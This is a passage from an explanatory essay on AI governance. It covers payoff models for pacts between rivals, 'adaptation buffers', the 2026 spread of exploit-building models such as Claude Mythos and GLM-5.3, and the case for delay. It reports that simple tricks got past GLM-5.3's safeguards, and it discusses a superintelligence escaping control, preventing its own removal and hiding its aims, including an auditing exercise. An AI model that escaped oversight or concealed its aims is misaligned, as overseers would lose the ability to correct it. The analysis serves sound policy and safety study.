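A law would deal with much of this. Companies that obey the same legal limit haven't made an agreement with each other, and the public can vote out the politicians who set it. Amodei's November outline is therefore a better answer to the antitrust problem than the waiver he asked for earlier. A waiver would let companies negotiate with less fear of lawsuits, but each could still refuse to agree. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal one,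 although they welcomed guidance from regulators.

### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that a pact on AI could work even if its members don't trust each other. The payoff table shows why this is possible. In the 10% column, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But suppose that any company that races loses 30. Racing against a slow rival then brings 42 instead of 72, which is less than the 50 from going slowly. Racing against a racer brings 15 instead of 45, which is less than the 18 from going slowly. Both companies now do better by going slowly, even if they don't trust each other.

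The penalty works only if the players believe it will be imposed, so they have to trust the inspectors and whoever imposes the punishment, rather than their rivals' good intentions. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to double to 60 to have the same effect.

The policing of dirty money shows how rivals can hold each other to shared standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards for banking rules, and both the United States and China are members. It has no treaty or police force. Experts from member countries assess how well each country follows the standards, and the organisation publishes a "grey list" of those with serious failings. Banks and investors then become more cautious about these countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working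 paper, estimates that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

A similar body for AI could inspect countries' rules and recommend that chip makers and cloud companies refuse to supply countries that let developers ignore a limit. This might work well on a moderately powerful country that wanted to use loose rules to attract AI companies. The members wouldn't have to be friendly, as long as they shared an interest in keeping cheats out of the market.

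The United States and China matter most and would be the hardest to punish. The task force has never put either on its grey list, although its assessors have found serious gaps in both. America and its allies control the supply of the best chips, so a threat to cut America off wouldn't be credible. China already faces chip controls, which leaves less to threaten it with, though Washington could offer to relax them in return for restraint. If either country broke an agreement to slow down, the main penalty would be that the other started racing again. That penalty is serious only if each country can detect the other's cheating before the cheater's lead is too large to close.

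## What should governments do if prevention only buys time?

A pact between the United States and China might hold for years and still collapse. People who accept that governments can at most delay a dangerous capability have drawn four different conclusions. Some think careful companies and governments should build the technology themselves. Others think society should prepare for it, or that a delay is worth having anyway. A few think governments need enough power to make prevention last.

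### If others will build it anyway, why not join them?

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, which argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

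There is a good case for joining the race to build AI. A company at the frontier sees dangerous abilities before anyone else, and it can hold back a model or give it to defenders first, which an outsider can't. A government whose companies lead has more to offer in a negotiation. But joining can also add to the competition. Google was well ahead in 2015, and it now has three more well-funded rivals, partly because the founders of each thought the technology was coming anyway.

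Suppose three careless companies are racing, and whichever finishes first has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company is considering joining. It would have a one-in-four chance of winning and, if it won, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nothing else changes, its entry cuts the overall risk from 30% to 27.5%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, adding three percentage points to each company's risk, the total rises to 30.5%. In this example, joining helps only if it adds less than 2.5 points to each company's risk. Nobody knows the real figures, and people about to found an AI company are badly placed to estimate them.

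Staying out is also less effective when someone else can do the job, but it isn't pointless. If an engineer turns down a job and the company's next choice is 95% as good, the company loses 5% of what the engineer would have done. The replacement probably leaves a gap somewhere else, too. The huge offers AI companies make to top researchers suggest that some of these researchers are hard to replace.

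Believing that a race is inevitable can help cause one. In the assurance game described earlier, each of two worried companies would rather go slowly if it trusts the other to do the same. If someone convinces each company that the other is certain to race, racing becomes the sensible choice for both.

A reason for joining may also stop applying while the project continues. The physicist Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he resigned in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building one. Almost all his colleagues stayed. A company or government that joins the AI race to make it safer should therefore decide beforehand what would make it leave.

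### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner starts from the same premise but wants governments to concentrate on defence. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Suppose a model first shows some ability in January and anyone can download an equivalent in July. The buffer is six months. Developers can extend it to nine by holding back the downloadable version until October. Researchers can also extend it to nine, without any restrictions, by foreseeing the ability the previous October. Toner supports both methods. In her view, the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were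 close to providing such help.

The idea builds on a broader framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and damage follows. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps. Adaptation means acting on the last three, on the assumption that the first two will happen.

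One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign government. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its staff's contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to spot fake emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence). And it can keep false documents among the real ones, so the buyer can't rely on what the criminal stole (remedy).

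Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle can be slow, and they note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a stronger case for resilience in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restrictions can keep a dangerous AI capability from the public for a few months at most. A country that relied on restrictions would be exposed as soon as someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

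They point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. AI may help people plan a biological attack, but attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA without controlling AI.

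The software comparison is only partly reassuring. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build a working attack that uses it, called an exploit. The older tools mostly found flaws, while recent AI models have become much better at building exploits. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which have weak defences. They argue that governments have done so little about it because resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

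### How long was the head start on Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Epoch AI found that it was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept it from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, as it explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build and maintain important software, so they could find flaws in that software before attackers did. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

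The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which much of the internet depends on. The table shows the progress of that work as of 22 May.

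| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Flaws that those people confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Anthropic sent some reports without checking them because maintainers asked it to. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow. But open-source software often depends on volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies fixing their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers used a weaker public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

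Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos, but OpenAI took a few weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model before Mythos had completed. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

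An open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, followed in August. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find software flaws and at first offered it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were public by mid-September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that models similar to Mythos had arrived. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

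By this account the buffer lasted about five months. Other measurements suggest it was longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so GLM-5.3 hadn't quite caught up with Mythos on that index. The gap seems to be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for models released before GLM-5.3, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

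What happened next is disputed. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, could see little change. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April. A few weeks later, in October, so many serious flaws and attacks came to light that some experts called the month "Black October" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*).

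By the end of October, Lambert (2026) was less comfortable with the word "fine". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he still largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it. He notes that a software flaw is only one part of an attack. A hacker who can break into Firefox, for example, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

Public infrastructure hadn't collapsed by then, which counts against the most alarming predictions. But this is only weak evidence that an open release in April would have been harmless, because by October defenders had spent six months using Mythos and similar models to fix flaws. Defenders had presumably found and reported some of the flaws that made October look so bad.

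Publishing a fix can also help attackers until users receive it, because anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes this delay between publication and delivery as the "patch gap". Faster updates would shorten the gap and make each month of an adaptation buffer more useful.

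The American government used its time badly. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), in early June the White House set up a voluntary system for reviewing models. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a developer that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model may hesitate to tell a government that behaves like this. A legal duty to report such findings would help, because the developer would no longer have a choice.

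Intelligence and security agencies seem to have stopped relying on restricting access to AI. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from hostile actors.

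### Where adaptation stops working

Five months is useful to a software company, which can fix a flaw in days and send everyone the update, but it is very little time for a health ministry. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases all take a long time to prepare. Governments would have to start preparing them before any model had the dangerous ability. Most of them would also help against natural pandemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted if the AI threat turned out to be small.

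Toner is pessimistic about our chances of adapting if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have a lot of experience with technologies that give criminals better tools, but none with machines more capable than humans, and she is much less confident that adapting over time would work against such machines.

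The buffer has this limit because it begins when someone creates a capability and ends when the capability spreads. If a superintelligence escapes its developer's control, the harm can begin with the first copy, leaving no buffer. Society would have to prepare before the system existed, without being able to study it.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to decide better than people, until people can no longer supervise it. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes jobs, require human approval for some decisions, and remove AI systems that make harmful decisions. These precautions are sensible while people can still remove the AI, but they would do little against a system that could prevent its own removal.

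### What does a delay have to buy?

If a technology is dangerous from the moment it is created, governments can buy time only by delaying its creation. About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might save many of them. If it would save them all, which is a generous assumption, a one-year delay would mean 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. With more than eight billion people alive, the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

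Whether a year would reduce the risk by that much depends on what people did with it. Not every task would fit into a short delay. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to fix each serious flaw that Mythos found, but developing tamper-proof chips for inspections might take years. Nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way to tell whether an AI is hiding its aims.

Governments can also use the time to build institutions they will need anyway. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the United States to expand its AI testing centre and develop tests for open-weight models on the assumption that someone will remove the safeguards. Without such tests, they expect frightened officials to leave decisions about these models to security agencies, which tend to favour secrecy and blanket bans.

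A badly designed delay can make the restart more dangerous. If developers stopped training large models for two years while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at its recent rate, they would have about 11 times as much computing power when they resumed. Models might then improve in a single jump instead of several steps, which would give people less chance to learn along the way. A long halt should therefore limit chip production too, or end gradually.

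Timing matters because a country or company can probably delay only so much before rivals overtake it or voters lose patience. A delay is more useful when existing models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them. This is Amodei's reason for preferring a slowdown now to a pause in 2023. But people who wait for the perfect moment may miss it, particularly if AI starts improving itself quickly.

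A delay also needs a test for when to end it. Without one, it could end because people lose interest, or continue after it's no longer needed. In one possible test, researchers would train models with hidden aims and other teams would try to find those aims. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with four teams. Three found the hidden aim, but the fourth didn't, and it could only talk to the model, not examine its weights or training data. A government could require outside teams to succeed in nearly all such exercises before developers went further. Passing wouldn't be enough on its own, because a superintelligence might hide its aims better than these models do.

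### Could surveillance make prevention last?

Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis suggests that delay may not be enough. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, no government can reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, no authority can reliably settle problems between states, and people's motives vary enormously. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition".

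The "easy nukes" described earlier show why ordinary policing might fail. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried once and the police stopped 99.99% of attempts, there would still be a 55% chance that at least one succeeded.

Bostrom therefore considers a far more extreme kind of policing. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would intervene when it found something suspicious. He calculates that at around $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He presents the system as a thought experiment and accepts that it could be terribly abused.

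The danger is that abuse would be permanent. Dictatorships have fallen when foreign armies defeated them, when soldiers refused orders, or when a ruler died without a strong successor. A global surveillance state would have no foreign enemies, and AI could replace many of the soldiers and informers it would otherwise need. Its founders might have good intentions, but everyone who later controlled it would need them too. If there were a 1% chance each year that a tyrant took over, the chance of it happening within a century would be 63%. People who think it is hopeless to prevent a technology forever should be just as doubtful about preventing the abuse of this much power forever.

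Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reply that they need nothing like this. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. As long as training cutting-edge models takes huge data centres, inspectors could monitor those and leave ordinary people alone.

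That is a good answer for now, though a ban on AI training would still be more intrusive than nuclear controls are. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips run customers' work, such as medical research and private conversations, so checking what the chips are doing can expose that work.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the answer also has a time limit. They think that if chips and algorithms keep improving, meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years. To prevent this, they would also stop the research. So a ban can continue to put only narrow limits on the public only if governments also restrict what scientists may study and publish.

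Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want such powers to specify where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or prevent researchers from moving abroad. In the history they describe, governments have sometimes limited new powers and sometimes expanded them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Terrorist attacks with dynamite, however, led to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

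Legislators could write a stopping point into the ban. It could apply only to clusters above a stated size, exempt home computers, and expire every few years unless legislators renewed it. If algorithms improved so much that enforcement meant searching people's homes, the ban would lapse. Someone who puts the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 1% has good reason to insist on these terms, though anyone who thinks that outcome almost certain won't accept them.
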